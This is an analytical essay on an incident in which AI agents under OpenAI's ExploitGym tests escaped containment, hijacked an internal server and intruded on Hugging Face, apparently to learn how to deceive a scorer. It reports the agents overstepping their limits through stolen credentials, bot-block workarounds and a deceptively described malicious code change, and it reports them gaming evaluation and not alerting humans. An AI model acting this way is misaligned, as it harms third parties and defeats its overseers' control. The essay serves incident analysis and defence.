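By the time of the attack, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. However, they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got each flag. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so they could deceive it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI never switched on such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

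The main evidence is the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. METR used AI agents to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could receive several labels.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
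| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These add up to 367 labels, or almost four per agent. When the labelling agents had to pick one main reason, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

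GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, produced the labels, and METR had no time to check them closely. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. The agents' situation is better evidence for METR's conclusion than the labels are. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so a stolen solution would have been little use to them.

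OpenAI instead emphasizes that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions. According to Elastic, Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was challenge solutions in five datasets. An agent could have opened those files for answers or for clues about scoring, so the access doesn't settle which it wanted. In both accounts the larger aim was a passing score, though not always the agent's own, since some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer.

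### Three classifications of one incident

| Classification | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| An attack with tactics | The steps of the intrusion and what each was for | Why OpenAI's test produced an attack |
| An unintentional failure by the developer | The conditions that led the agents to attack | The agents' choices, and the staff's |
| A deliberate act without malice | That the agents knew they were exceeding their task | The individual steps, and the weaknesses to repair |

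Elastic, whose customers need to detect such intrusions, treats the incident as an attack. It names OpenAI's models as the adversary and counts OpenAI among the victims, because the agents had broken out of OpenAI's systems too. The same month, Google DeepMind proposed an ATT&CK-style list for a hypothetical AI adversary.

Elastic maps the intrusion to six tactics, from Initial Access to Command and Control. The list omits Collection and Exfiltration, although the agents were seeking information from Hugging Face. Without those two tactics, the intrusion looks much like the early stages of a ransomware attack. Even a complete list of tactics would leave out the impossible tasks.

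OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended and as a case of reward hacking, which Microsoft's 2019 catalogue lists among unintentional failures. This classification draws attention to causes OpenAI can change. The company found that agents able to work longer were more likely to join the message board, and that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for going beyond permitted methods.

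The word "unintentional" describes the outcome, since nobody at OpenAI wanted an attack on Hugging Face, but it can hide decisions that staff made on purpose. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July investigators found that somebody had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI later attributed the takeover to its agents. The company took the server offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

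The third classification relies on Avižienis and colleagues' distinction between acting deliberately and meaning to cause harm. In the transcripts METR sampled, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, so they were not simply confused about what OpenAI had asked for. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, calling it social engineering. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

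Whether the agents acted without malice is more debatable. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description, which METR calls "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive". But the agents seem to have wanted information, with the damage to Hugging Face as a side effect. METR's phrase describes their conduct, so an analyst could accept it and still record the objective as non-malicious.

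The three classifications are compatible because they take different viewpoints, those of the company under attack, the developer and the agents. The record of the email assistant in the previous section had no place for this combination, because its motive field would be "none" only if nobody had attacked. Here the agents attacked without a person ordering it, so the record needs one field for the agents' apparent motive and another for whether a human directed them.

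### A tactic as a function

MITRE describes a tactic as what the adversary "is trying to" do, which could mean either what the attacker intends or what the step does for the operation. The difference seldom matters with human intruders, since someone who signs in with a stolen password nearly always means to get in. It matters with AI agents because people disagree about whether a language model has intentions. If a tactic is defined by what the step does for the operation, signing in with a stolen password is Initial Access whether a person or an AI agent does it.

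Not every result of a step is its function. On 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, agents overloaded one of OpenAI's internal servers until it went down. A saboteur who did this would be pursuing Impact, but these agents were using the server to exchange messages, and the outage cut them off.

One test is whether the agents would have looked for another way to get the same result. When Hugging Face rejected some of their requests as coming from bots, several agents began looking for workarounds, so the requests were probably meant to gain access. The agents had no apparent reason to look for another way to crash a server they depended on, so the outage was an effect of their activity and not a tactic.

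This test also works for failed steps. A rejected login still has the function of Initial Access if the agent then tries another way in. Repetition alone is weaker evidence. Elastic notes that the agents sometimes repeated actions that had already succeeded, possibly because several were working in parallel or had lost track of earlier work.

A defender can apply the test without reading the agent's reasoning, which outsiders seldom have. Hugging Face had only its own records of the intrusion, from which it reconstructed about 17,600 actions. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the attack and shut it down days before OpenAI made the connection. In its 16 July disclosure, quoted by Willison, Hugging Face said it didn't yet know which language model was involved.

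Knowing the function of an attacker's actions seems to be enough to detect and stop an intrusion. A company has to replace stolen credentials whether a criminal or an agent under test is using them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly finds that the operator's speed and autonomy are new, rather than its actions.

### Predicting the next step

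Function is less useful for predicting what an intruder will do next. With the same access, a criminal might have encrypted Hugging Face's data and demanded a ransom, whereas the agents searched for material about their tests. A defender who knew the agents' goal could have protected the benchmark datasets first. The agents left clues to that goal in their traces, which according to Elastic included task identifiers and references to scores.

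To predict steps like the ones these agents took, however, a defender has to know what the attacker believes as well as what it wants. A defender who knew that the agents wanted a passing score, that they already had the correct flags and that OpenAI would accept them would naturally have expected them to submit the flags and stop. They carried on because they believed in a check that didn't exist. One of the main coordinating agents also hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the programs it had to exploit, and assigned other agents to look for a link, but they found none.

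Even that might not have helped much for some agents. METR found that many had no clear idea how the attack would serve their goal and joined hoping to find something interesting.

Knowing the agents' motive is more useful for preventing a repeat. Stronger isolation limits what agents can do, whatever their motive, while removing impossible tasks gives them less reason to try to escape. Instructions can also change what they attempt. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave models the standing instructions and surrounding software of its coding product, Codex, and found that their tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym tests could fall to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish the agents' "motives" and how training and deployment produced them.

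### Responsibility without an attacker's intent

Responsibility for an attack may depend on the motives of people who never wanted one. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His main allegation is that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta argues that this endangers the public and makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law. He is asking a judge to order changes and to make the company give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

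According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. That argument depends on what the company knew and should have expected, not on whether the agents had intentions or anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in.

OpenAI's chronology supports both sides. Its agents had been leaving each other messages on an internal server since May, and some had reached the Internet without permission by the end of that month. The alert of 27 June and the compromised server of 5 July followed. But OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and says its incident response leaders hadn't recognised the significance of the messages. Expecting agents to misuse a company's own server is also different from expecting them to attack another company, so the case may depend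 partly on how specific the warning signs had to be.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He may be right that it is unfair to sue only OpenAI, but his reply could also help California, because it is easier to argue that a danger was foreseeable if every major lab had identified it.

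The agents' motive is also relevant as evidence of what OpenAI could have expected. Bonta alleges that the company developed models that cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems monitoring them. If OpenAI knew that its models cheated when they couldn't pass honestly, it had more reason to expect trouble from a test with impossible tasks. An investigator assessing that claim would need to know what the staff had learned about cheating and when, which a list of the attack's tactics wouldn't include.
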